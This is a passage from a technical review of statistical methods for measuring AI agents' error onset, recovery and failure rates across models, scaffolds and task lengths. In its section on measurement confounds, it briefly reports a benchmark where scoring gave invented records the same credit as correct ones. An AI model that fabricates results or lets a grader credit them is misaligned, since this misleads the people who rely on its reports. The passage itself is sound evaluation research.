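Yang recommends deleting the failed call as a remedy, but here it made repetition far worse. The model always chose its most likely next token, so putting it back in the situation that produced the mistake produced the same mistake again. As Gumaan points out, random sampling would weaken this result. These runs, shown in the last row, contain the most repeated errors, although the agent had no record of having made any. A string of identical errors in a log is therefore not enough to show self-conditioning.

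Reducing repetition also didn't raise the success rate, though 24 tasks are too few to measure that well. The models are much smaller than those most people use as agents. Based on a line Gumaan fitted through the six models, the effect would end at about 38 billion parameters, but this estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Sinha and colleagues' large models without thinking were still affected by past errors, which is another reason for caution.

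### Designs that separate the causes

Repeated runs of each task are the most useful addition to an ordinary set of logs, because they let us compare steps with and without earlier errors within the same task. In the first false alarm, this comparison removes the apparent effect of earlier errors, since the onset rate is 2% in easy tasks and 10% in hard ones whether or not the agent has already made an error.

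Estimating a separate rate for every task in the regression creates a bias in the other direction if each task has few steps. Suppose a task has 20 on-track steps and two onsets at random positions. After an onset, one onset is left among the other 19 steps, a rate of 5.3%. After a step without an onset, two are left among the other 19, or 10.5%. Independent errors therefore seem to make each other less likely. With ten runs per task, the invented agent would have about 167 on-track steps and ten onsets per task, and the bias would shrink to around half a percentage point. A *random effect* avoids most of the problem by treating the task rates as draws from one distribution and estimating its spread. Every run starts with no past errors, so we don't have to model errors from before the record began.

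Task effects can't account for differences between runs of the same task. One run may choose a sound approach and another a fragile one that keeps breaking, so the second will have more errors both early and late.

The strongest design adapts the edited-history experiment to real agent runs. Experimenters save the files and the transcript at a point where the agent has just repaired an error, then continue from that point many times. In half of the continuations, the transcript keeps the error and its repair, and in the other half it shows a route of about the same length that reaches the same files without the error. The task, the step number and the state of the work are identical, so any difference in later error onsets comes from the history. To study duration dependence, experimenters can start from an unrepaired error and vary the number of failed repairs in the transcript.

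Such an experiment needs about 1,200 continuations in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the onset rate from 6% to 9%, if researchers count only the next step. It needs fewer if they follow each continuation for several steps. The edited transcript also has to be believable. Sinha and colleagues worried that their altered answers no longer matched the model's written reasoning, so they tried generating reasoning that did. Gumaan compared neutral messages of different lengths to check that length didn't explain the result. A third group with an unedited but shortened transcript would provide a similar check.

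An agent's developer should run this test on the model and scaffold they use. The models in these experiments are at least a generation old, and both thinking and the way a scaffold trims the context can change the result.

### What to fit if the assumption fails

Adding states is often enough. For the self-conditioning agent, we can split "on track" into "no errors so far" and "after a repair", and keep everything else. A run that has just repaired an error leaves the second state with probability 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 per step, so a quarter of those stretches end in success and three quarters in another error. The chance of success after a repair is

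$$s_2=0.25+0.75\times\tfrac23\times s_2=0.50,$$

and the chance from the start is 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅔ × 0.50 = 0.60.

A chain with a single on-track state would estimate an onset rate of 0.08 for this agent. The flow-balance identity guarantees that its overall success rate, 60%, would be correct. But it would also estimate a 60% chance of success for a run that has just repaired its first error, when the true chance is 50%. Someone using the chain to decide whether to continue that run or restart it would get the wrong answer.

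If the recovery rate depends on the time spent in error, a semi-Markov model is more suitable. We estimate a separate recovery rate for each step of a spell by dividing the number of recoveries after that step by the number of spells that reached it, and do the same for failures. Few spells last long, so we can group the later steps or fit a smooth curve. These estimates require accurate records of when each spell began. Broomfield, Weibull and Crowther (2021), in *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model*, let the rates depend on two time scales at once, such as the time since the start and the time since the patient fell ill. A model of an agent that both drifts over the run and gets stuck in errors would need both time scales.

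If a repaired run is as good as new, calculating the chance of eventual success requires only the share of error spells that end in recovery. An agent that recovers from two thirds of its errors succeeds in two thirds of its runs, whether its recovery rate stays constant or falls as a spell goes on. Duration dependence matters more for deciding how long to wait before intervening and for estimating the chance of success within a step budget.

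To account for heterogeneity, the model needs random effects or separate groups of tasks. In a *mover–stayer* model, some subjects never change state, which might describe tasks on which an agent never errs. *Analysis of panel data under hidden mover–stayer models* (Yi, He and He, 2017) combines this idea with misclassified states, so that false alarms caused by heterogeneity and by misclassification aren't mistaken for each other.

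The Aalen–Johansen estimator is still enough if we only need the share of runs that is on track, in error or finished at each step, and any censoring is independent. When several runs share a task, *Nonparametric analysis of nonhomogeneous multi-state processes based on clustered observations* provides estimators for both Markov and non-Markov processes, with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

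Estimating what happens next to a particular group of runs requires a *landmark* estimator. For runs that are in error at step 10, for example, it follows only those runs from that step onward. The estimate is less precise because it uses fewer runs. Only about 36 of the invented agent's 300 runs are in error at step 10, so the share that recovers from that error could be estimated only to within about 15 percentage points.

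*A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* (2020) discards less data by testing each kind of move separately. It restricts the data to the landmark group only for moves that appear to depend on the past, and uses all the data for the rest. In one example from Norwegian records of sick leave, disability and work, six of eight moves showed strong evidence of such dependence. The other two had p-values of 0.067 and 0.206. Treating a move with a p-value of 0.067 as Markov is risky, and with a few hundred agent runs many real dependencies would produce similar p-values. It is safer to calculate the answer with and without the Markov assumption and see whether the difference would change the decision.

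## Comparing rates across models, scaffolds and task types

If one agent recovers from errors at a rate of 0.20 per step and another at 0.15, the gap might come from the language model, the scaffold, the tasks, or a labeller who treats the two agents differently. A regression can separate these causes only if they vary independently across the runs.

### A regression for each kind of move

A *multinomial logit* model compares the probability of each move between states with the probability of staying put. For onsets, the equation is

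$$\ln\frac{P(\text{onset})}{P(\text{stay on track})}=\alpha+\beta_m+\gamma_s+\delta_k+(\beta\gamma)_{ms}+(\beta\delta)_{mk}+(\gamma\delta)_{sk}+\theta c+u_{\text{task}},$$

where *m* is the model, *s* the scaffold, *k* the task type, *c* the context length and *u* a task effect. The terms in brackets are *interactions*, which allow a scaffold to help one model more than another. Success, recovery and failure have equations of the same form, each with its own coefficients. The recovery and failure equations use staying in error as the comparison.

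For example, suppose scaffold B runs the tests after every edit and scaffold A doesn't, and B's coefficient in the recovery equation is 0.69. Since e<sup>0.69</sup> is about 2, switching from A to B doubles the odds that the agent recovers at the next step instead of staying in error, given the same task, model and context length. If the equation includes interactions, this applies only to the reference model and task type. The recovery rate itself less than doubles. For the invented agent, the chance of recovering would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, while the chance of staying in error would fall from 0.70 to 0.58 and the chance of failing from 0.10 to 0.08.

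A comparison of complete scaffolds should leave context length out of the regression. A scaffold that summarises old steps may prevent errors by keeping the context short, and its coefficient would exclude that benefit if the regression included context length. Including context length helps to explain why one scaffold does better than another.

When clock time matters more than steps, the usual choice is a *proportional-intensities* model. Gorfine and colleagues write the intensity of moving from state *i* to state *j* as

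$$\lambda_{ij}(t\mid x)=\lambda_{ij}(t)\,e^{x\beta_{ij}},$$

where *x* holds the covariates and the baseline λ<sub>ij</sub>(*t*) can change freely over time. The quantity e<sup>β</sup> is a *hazard ratio*. A value of 0.5 halves the intensity at every moment.

Each move needs its own coefficients because a covariate can affect one move and not another. In the arthritis data that Gorfine and colleagues analyse, a raised marker of inflammation more than doubled the rate at which patients went from 1–4 damaged joints to 5–9 (hazard ratio 2.17). The marker's hazard ratios for the moves before and after that one were 1.27 and 0.70, neither clearly different from 1. Similarly, running tests after every edit may help an agent find its errors without preventing any, which a single coefficient for "reliability" would not show.

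### Shared tasks and crossed designs

The equations need task effects because a hard task affects every run on it, and this effect can look like self-conditioning. Making the task effects random also allows the results to apply to new tasks of the same kind. Onset and recovery should have separate but correlated task effects, because a task that causes many errors may also make them hard to repair.

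Comparisons are more precise when the agents work on the same tasks. Suppose two agents like the invented agent each make 300 runs on 30 tasks, and the recovery rate varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the agents work on different tasks, the difference between their recovery rates has a margin of error of about ±0.054. If they work on the same tasks, and a hard task lowers both rates equally, the margin falls to ±0.035.

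In a *crossed* design, every model runs in every scaffold. If one model ran only in scaffold A and another only in scaffold B, no regression could separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) crosses models and scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks for this reason.

Public leaderboards are only partly crossed. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models (counting different reasoning settings as different models) and 13 scaffolds. Their logistic regression has random effects for the model, scaffold and task and for each pair of these. They used it to calculate *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. With *T* tasks and *S* scaffolds, it is

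$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{task}}}{T}+\dfrac{V_{\text{scaffold}}}{S}+\dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{TS}}.$$

Here *V*<sub>model</sub> is the variance between models, *V*<sub>task</sub> measures how much the gaps between models change from task to task, *V*<sub>scaffold</sub> measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold, and *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the remaining variance. Adding tasks doesn't shrink the scaffold term, so if *V*<sub>scaffold</sub> is as large as *V*<sub>model</sub>, the reliability with two scaffolds can't exceed 1/(1 + ½) = 0.67.

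Rankings of complete agents (a model in a particular scaffold) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 on every benchmark, while rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Most of these benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The figures are based on whether agents passed or failed tasks, so they don't apply directly to recovery rates, but an analysis of recovery would have the same structure.

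*Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports more promising results for separating the two contributions. It split ability on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into model and scaffold parts, using 112 model-scaffold combinations that covered 38 models. The model parts correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from runs in a single common scaffold. Some of this agreement is built in, because the full data included those runs. Each model was also run in only about three scaffolds, which left little room for the two sets of estimates to differ.

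Even a fully crossed design can credit a model with recoveries that the scaffold performs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark whose original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. When the models had to make the scaffold's decisions themselves and the scoring compared their records with the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to zero. A log from the original scaffold would contain many recoveries from failed requests, but none of them would be evidence about the model. It is therefore worth recording whether the model or the scaffold chose each repair.

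### Partial pooling when errors are rare

For the seven models and three scaffolds in *Failure as a Process*, with four task types, the full regression would need 49 coefficients per equation, or 196 for all four moves. Some combinations would have only a handful of recoveries, or none.

*Partial pooling* treats the coefficients of similar agents as draws from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread from the data. Suppose recovery rates in a group of agents average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A beta distribution with these values has the same weight as 63 extra steps in error containing 12.6 recoveries, so the pooled estimate is (recoveries + 12.6)/(steps in error + 63):

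| Steps in error | Recoveries | Agent's own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Pooling moves the first agent's estimated rate most of the way to the group average because 30 steps are weak evidence that the agent is unusual. The second agent has enough data that its estimate stays close to its observed rate.

Hardy and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of estimate ranks models better than simple average scores do. Their pooled model effects agreed more closely with the rankings on four outside benchmarks, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79, against 0.46 for average scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

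Pooling can't replace a connected design, because if two groups of agents share no models, scaffolds or tasks, the estimated difference between them comes from the assumed distribution. Pooling also assumes that an agent with few errors is otherwise like the rest of its group, which there is good reason to doubt.

### Agents that make only hard errors

An agent may have few errors because it avoids the easy ones. Suppose easy errors have a 0.30 chance of recovery per step, hard errors have a 0.10 chance, and both have a 0.10 chance of failure. Agents A and B are equally good at repairing each kind, but B never makes the easy ones:

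| Agent | Easy errors | Hard errors | Steps in error | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 750 | 125 | 0.17 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 |

B's recovery rate is much lower than A's, even though B is no worse at recovering and has fewer failures (50 to A's 75). Restricting the comparison to tasks where every agent made errors, as Duan and colleagues did with ReInBench, only partly solves the problem, because agents can make different errors on the same task.

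*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) may show this effect in three older models. Each model attempted 500 school maths problems and then reviewed its wrong answers. DeepSeek-Chat, which was right 94% of the time, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku made about five times as many errors and corrected 27% and 29% of them. Li suggests that DeepSeek corrected a smaller share because its errors were "deeper". Only 22% of its errors were calculation slips, compared with 62% of GPT-3.5's. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and each model classified its own errors.

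The same problem arises in medicine, as in a trial of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery that Gorfine and colleagues examine. The treatment cut the rate of recurrence by 40%, but among patients whose cancer returned, the treated ones died at a 27% higher rate. The drugs may have done some harm, or they may have prevented the milder recurrences and left the more dangerous ones. Randomisation made the two groups comparable at the start of the trial, but not among the patients who relapsed. Gorfine and colleagues warn of this *collider bias*, which arises from comparing only people who have reached a state that both the treatment and unrecorded factors affect.

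One remedy is to record the type of each error and add it to the recovery equation. Labellers have to judge the type from the error itself. If they called an error hard because the agent failed to fix it, the adjustment would also remove real differences in recovery.

Another remedy is to give every agent the same injected errors. This makes the comparison fair, but agents may treat injected errors differently from their own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models produced more phrases that signal a correction when an error came from outside than when it was their own (74% more on one dataset and 180% more on another). The study exaggerates this contrast because the models' own errors were ones they had already left uncorrected. Recovery rates from injected errors are therefore useful for comparing agents, but they may differ from recovery rates in ordinary runs.

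### Labellers that treat two agents differently

If a labeller is equally accurate for both agents, its mistakes usually make a real difference between them look smaller. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, true onset rates of 0.06 and 0.03 are measured as 0.095 and 0.0725, so a ratio of 2 shrinks to about 1.3. Epidemiologists call this *non-differential* misclassification. In *differential* misclassification, the labeller's accuracy depends on the agent, which can create a difference where there is none.

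Suppose two agents both have the invented agent's true rates, but one writes in a style that triggers more false alarms:

| | Agent with more false alarms | Agent with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True onset rate | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Apparent onset rate | 0.112 | 0.086 |
| True recovery rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Apparent recovery rate | 0.458 | 0.398 |

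The first agent seems to make errors about 30% more often and to recover from them more easily. With 300 runs each, the gap in onset rates is more than four standard errors, so it would be statistically significant. The conclusion drawn from it would still be wrong, and collecting more runs would only make that conclusion look more certain.

Correcting both agents' onset rates with one label-error matrix can widen a false difference between them. If an analyst measures the labeller's accuracy on the second agent and uses it for both, the corrected rates are 0.095 and 0.060, and the false difference grows from about 30% to nearly 60%.

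*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that differences in a judge's error rates from one agent to another can distort comparisons between agents. The study compared 20 pairs of related versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues. Three language models judged whether each patch worked, and the study checked their verdicts against the issues' tests. Each judge's error rates depended on which version wrote the patch, even after controlling for the issue and whether the patch worked. The difference was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair. Judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. On a set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because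 it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the official score.

Those judges gave one verdict per run, so their error rates can't be used for step labels. But if step labellers also miss more of a capable agent's errors, capable agents will look more reliable than they are.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's verdicts using a sample that people have also labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when two models share one such sample, any difference in the judge's accuracy between them biases the comparison. The correction divides that bias by *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a low *J* enlarges it. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the shared correction gave a confident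 estimate of the difference between the models, but with the wrong sign.

The remedy is to let the labeller's accuracy depend on the agent, in the same way as the transition rates do:

$$\ln\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{specificity}}=\kappa+\kappa_{\text{agent}},\qquad\ln\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}=\eta+\eta_{\text{agent}}.$$

A hidden Markov model can include these terms in its label-error matrix. Estimating them reliably requires an expert to re-read a gold subset of runs from *every* agent, without knowing which agent produced which run. In the example, the gap between specificities of 0.95 and 0.98 would be a little over three standard errors with 50 runs from each agent, but only about 1.5 with ten. Even with 50, uncertainty about the two specificities leaves the difference between the corrected onset rates uncertain by about ±0.02. Detecting a real difference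 smaller than that would require a larger gold subset or a better labeller.

The same labeller, with the same instructions, should also label every agent's runs. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge with 14 billion parameters that checked every step raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, while one with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100. Anyone who used a different labeller for each agent could easily mistake a difference between the labellers for a difference between the agents.

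### A survival study of 84,540 runs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* is a large example of regression on steps. Its task is based on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent either waits or takes the smaller reward, which ends the episode. Taking the smaller reward is the event, and episodes in which the agent never takes it are censored at step 20.

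The study crossed four factors. Agents worked alone or saw what others chose. The prompt gave them an age (child, adult, senior or none) and an attitude to marshmallows (craving, liking, neutral or none). The agents either had to use a tool for questioning themselves or could choose not to. Each of the 64 resulting conditions ran on eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

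The regression again has one row per step:

$$\ln\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)}=\alpha_t+x\beta,$$

where *h*(*t*) is the chance of claiming at step *t* for an agent that has waited until then. Each step has its own α, so the baseline risk can take any shape, and *x* contains the conditions and the model. The odds ratios were:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for claiming |
|---|---|
| Child or adult | 8.65 |
| Senior or adult | 5.60 |
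| No age or adult | 0.90 |
| Liking or craving | 0.45 |
| Neutral or craving | 0.26 |
| No attitude or craving | 0.24 |
| Self-questioning required or optional | 1.10 |
| Alone or seeing others | 0.99 |

All the effects except the last were statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. At a step where an "adult" agent has a 1% chance of claiming, a "child" agent has about an 8% chance. Requiring self-questioning raises a 1% chance only to 1.1%, an effect that a smaller study would probably have missed.

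Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. The study also gives a figure of 17.6%, which may be an average over conditions. The timing differed between models. The risk of claiming early was low throughout for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, was concentrated in the first few steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and rose a second time near the end for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Comparing only final success rates would have missed these patterns.

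The regression can't fully describe them either, because it adds a constant for each model to the same 20 step terms and so assumes that every model's risk rises and falls at the same steps. An interaction between model and step would remove that assumption. It would also be useful to know whether the personas affect all models equally, since Gemini alone accounts for about a third of the early claims. The published table of effects gives no coefficients for the models, and the specification has no random effects. Agents that see each other's choices may influence one another, in which case their runs are not fully independent and the p-values may be too small.

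The study shows that ordinary logistic regression can handle censoring and a risk that changes over time, and that a fully crossed design makes the coefficients easy to interpret. But its task is much simpler than estimating error rates. A claim is an action in the log, so no labeller has to judge whether one occurred. A claim also ends the episode, so there is no recovery to model. A study of errors needs a second set of equations for the steps after an error begins, where the problems of rare events and selection are worst.

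### A checklist for reporting a comparison

- Say whether the comparison is between models, scaffolds or complete agents, and whether the model or the scaffold decides on retries and other repairs.
- Show how many runs and tasks each combination of model, scaffold and task type has, including the empty combinations.
- Use the same definition of a step, the same labelling protocol and the same budget for every agent, and report how many runs hit the cap.
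- Give each agent's onsets, recoveries, steps on track and steps in error, so that readers can recalculate the rates.
- Report onset and recovery separately, with intervals that allow for differences between tasks.
- List the covariates and interactions, and convert odds ratios into probabilities for a typical step.
- Print pooled estimates next to the unpooled ones.
- Break the recovery rate down by type of error, or add a comparison on the same injected errors.
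- Name the exact version of the labeller, and give its sensitivity and specificity for each agent with the size of each gold subset.

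## Predicting success on longer tasks from short ones

The comparisons so far apply to tasks like those in the logs. Short tasks are easier to run and label than long ones, so one could estimate an agent's error and recovery rates on short tasks and use them to calculate how it would do on tasks ten times as long. This calculation assumes that the long tasks involve the same kinds of work and the same kinds of errors, and that the agent's rates are the same at step 150 as at step 15.

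A longer task gives the agent more work to do and more chances to go wrong. This differs from a larger step budget, which can only help because the task stays the same.

### A fixed amount of work

The invented agent finishes at random, with a 0.04 chance of success at each on-track step, so its tasks have no set length. Suppose instead that a task consists of *n* units of work. The agent completes one unit at each on-track step and none while it is in error, and after a recovery it carries on where it left off. It succeeds once it has finished all the units and repaired any remaining error. Its *fatal rate*, the chance per on-track step of an error that it never repairs, is still 0.06 × 1/3 = 0.02, so

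$$\text{success}=(1-0.02)^n.$$

| Units of work | Success with a fatal rate of 0.02 | Success with a fatal rate of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.018 | 0.006 |

If the true fatal rate is 0.02 and we estimate it as 0.025, the predicted success rate is still roughly right for a task of 25 units, but it is too low by a factor of almost three for a task of 200 units.

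The second invented agent never recovers from errors, but it has the same fatal rate as the first and so the same success rate at every length. The separate error and recovery rates still affect how long runs take. The first agent spends some steps repairing errors, so a successful run of 200 units takes it about 227 steps on average. A cap of 200 steps would therefore stop nearly all of its runs that would otherwise succeed.

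The formula also assumes that the number of chances to go wrong grows in proportion to the length of the task. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute this for text written by language models. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes) depend on distant context, and that the number of these decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text. If the invented agent similarly had decisive steps, and their number grew with the square root of the task's length, its success rate at 200 units would be 24% instead of 1.8%. If their number stopped growing after 25 units, the rate would stay at 60%. However, Arbuzov and colleagues rely on other people's results and fit no decay curves, and an agent's step is a much larger unit than a token. Their argument is a reason to test the formula on longer tasks, but it doesn't provide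 a better formula.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The invented agent's 300 runs contain 100 failures in 5,000 on-track steps, so the estimated fatal rate has a standard error of about 0.002. Its 95% interval, from 0.016 to 0.024, translates into a success rate of 55% to 67% at 25 units and 0.8% to 3.9% at 200. These ranges leave out differences between tasks and doubts about the labels. A simulation can include both:

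1. Resample the tasks, keeping each task's runs together, and resample the gold-labelled runs.
2. Refit the labeller's error rates, the agent's rates, and the spread of those rates between tasks.
3. Draw rates for new tasks from that spread, and simulate runs of the required length under the step cap that will apply.
4. Record the share of runs that succeed, repeat everything a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results.

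The estimates from each refit have to be used together. A mistake about the labeller's specificity, for example, shifts both the onset and recovery rates, so drawing them separately would give the wrong interval.

Differences in fatal rate between tasks matter most when the tasks are long. Suppose half of all tasks have a fatal rate of 0.01 and half have 0.03. At 25 units, the average success rate is 62%, close to the 60% for a uniform rate of 0.02. At 200 units, it is 6.8%, nearly four times the figure for the uniform rate, and almost all of the successes come from the easier tasks. A forecast that uses only the average rate would be too pessimistic for long tasks.

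No amount of simulation allows for rates that start to change after the longest run in the data.

### Half-lives in human time

The best-known evidence on success and task length comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

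Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant *hazard*, a fixed chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The fixed-work formula has the same shape, with a half-life of 34 units for the invented agent.

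If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should also be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

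Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with *Weibull* curves, which have one more parameter:

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where *S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of human time *t*, and *s* sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant. If κ is below 1, the hazard appears to fall as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it appears to rise. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

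A third possibility is that human time measures how hard a task is, instead of how long the agent is exposed to risk. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats it as a rating, like a chess player's. In a Bradley–Terry model, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its score, so an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). This is a special case of METR's own curve,

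$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

with β = 1. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, the three ideas give these predictions:

| Curve | Longest task with 99% success | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 84% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 74% | 50% | 9% |
| Bradley–Terry | 36 seconds | 80% | 50% | 11% |

The curves are similar near the horizon, where METR has the most informative data, but differ widely at the ends. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the fitted Weibull curve as on METR's, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. He concludes that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain.

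### Why the curve leaves the hazard open

Each point on these curves comes from a different set of tasks, although the curves look like survival curves. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this makes it impossible to tell from such a curve whether the hazard falls during a task.

The Bradley–Terry curve is a simple example. Suppose every task has a constant hazard λ, but λ differs between tasks and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*. The average success rate at length *t* is then

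$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h\,e^{-h\lambda}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}.$$

That is exactly the Bradley–Terry curve. The hazard seems to fall along this curve, although no task in the example has a falling hazard. The curve flattens because, as tasks get longer, more of the successes come from tasks with low hazards. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao's general result applies when all tasks share a Weibull shape *k* but each has its own difficulty multiplier. In this model, METR's curve with slope β is compatible with any *k* of β or more, and a Weibull fit to the curve also gives only a lower limit for *k*. Given Hamilton's κ of 0.6, the hazard within tasks could therefore fall, stay constant or rise, and collecting more tasks would not narrow this down.

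Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. In Zhao's model, a task with multiplier *Z* has success probability

$$p=e^{-Z(t/s)^k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}.$$

The left-hand formula is for one run, and the right-hand formula is for two independent runs that both succeed. Averaged over tasks, two runs at length *t* both succeed as often as one run at length 2<sup>1/*k*</sup>*t*. With a constant hazard, two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. If the hazard rises during a task, an agent that reaches the second half of the 60-minute task is more likely to fail there than it was in the first half, so the two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is.

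Here are three agents with the same single-run curve, which has β = 0.8 and a horizon of one hour:

| Hazard within a task | *k* | Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed | Length at which one run succeeds as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 33% | 143 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 120 minutes |
| Rises | 2 | 43% | 85 minutes |

The result assumes that runs of a task are independent once we account for the task's difficulty. If a shared server problem makes several runs fail together, their outcomes agree too often and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao therefore repeats the comparison using only runs from different batches, which are separated by gaps of at least an hour between start times. The result also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the number of repeat runs doesn't depend on difficulty in a way that changes with task length.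 Random errors in the human times can push the estimate towards a falling hazard.

Interpreting *k* as something that happens during a run also requires what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that a task of *t* minutes behaves like the same process run for *t* minutes. Every forecast in this section relies on this assumption, and METR's data can't test it.

### Repeated runs in METR's data

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's runs, with 170 and 228 tasks, of which 155 appear in both. The quantity of interest is 1/*k*, which is below 1 if the hazard rises. None of the main analyses gave a 95% interval entirely above 1 for any model, so they provide no evidence of a falling hazard. The table counts the leading models (those with horizons of at least 100 minutes) whose interval was entirely below 1:

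| Runs compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that METR timed with human attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row shows that the result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained the human times. The intervals are not corrected for the large number of comparisons, and the test for correlated runs would usually miss a moderate correlation.

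Taken literally, some of the estimates imply that the hazard rises very steeply. For GPT-5 in the older release, 1/*k* was 0.30 with runs from different batches. At that value, if the agent completes a particular task 90% of the time, doubling the task's length would reduce its success rate to about 36%, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

A less dramatic explanation is that the time a task takes a human is only a loose measure of its difficulty for an agent. In the extreme case, an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others. Two runs of the same task then both succeed as often as a single run does, and 1/*k* is zero, even if the risk of failure doesn't rise during a run. METR's data tend to support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all runs of a task by the same AI system had the same outcome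 in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent given the task's human time. Zhao accepts both explanations and says that separating them requires observing the same task at several lengths.

Forecasters therefore have no good reason to assume that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. They also have to measure directly, for each kind of task, how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

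### Human minutes and agent steps

A hazard per human minute is a different quantity from an onset rate or fatal rate per agent step. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) estimates both the human time and the number of tool calls each task requires. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

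The invented agent might attempt two 50-minute tasks, one with 6 units of work and one with 20. If its fatal rate is 0.02 per on-track step, it completes the first 89% of the time and the second 67% of the time. Its hazard per human minute is more than three times as high on the second task, although its rates per step are the same. Forecasting from step rates therefore requires an estimate of how many steps the longer task will take. That estimate should come from a reference solution or a similar source, because the length of the agent's successful runs depends on how often it went wrong.

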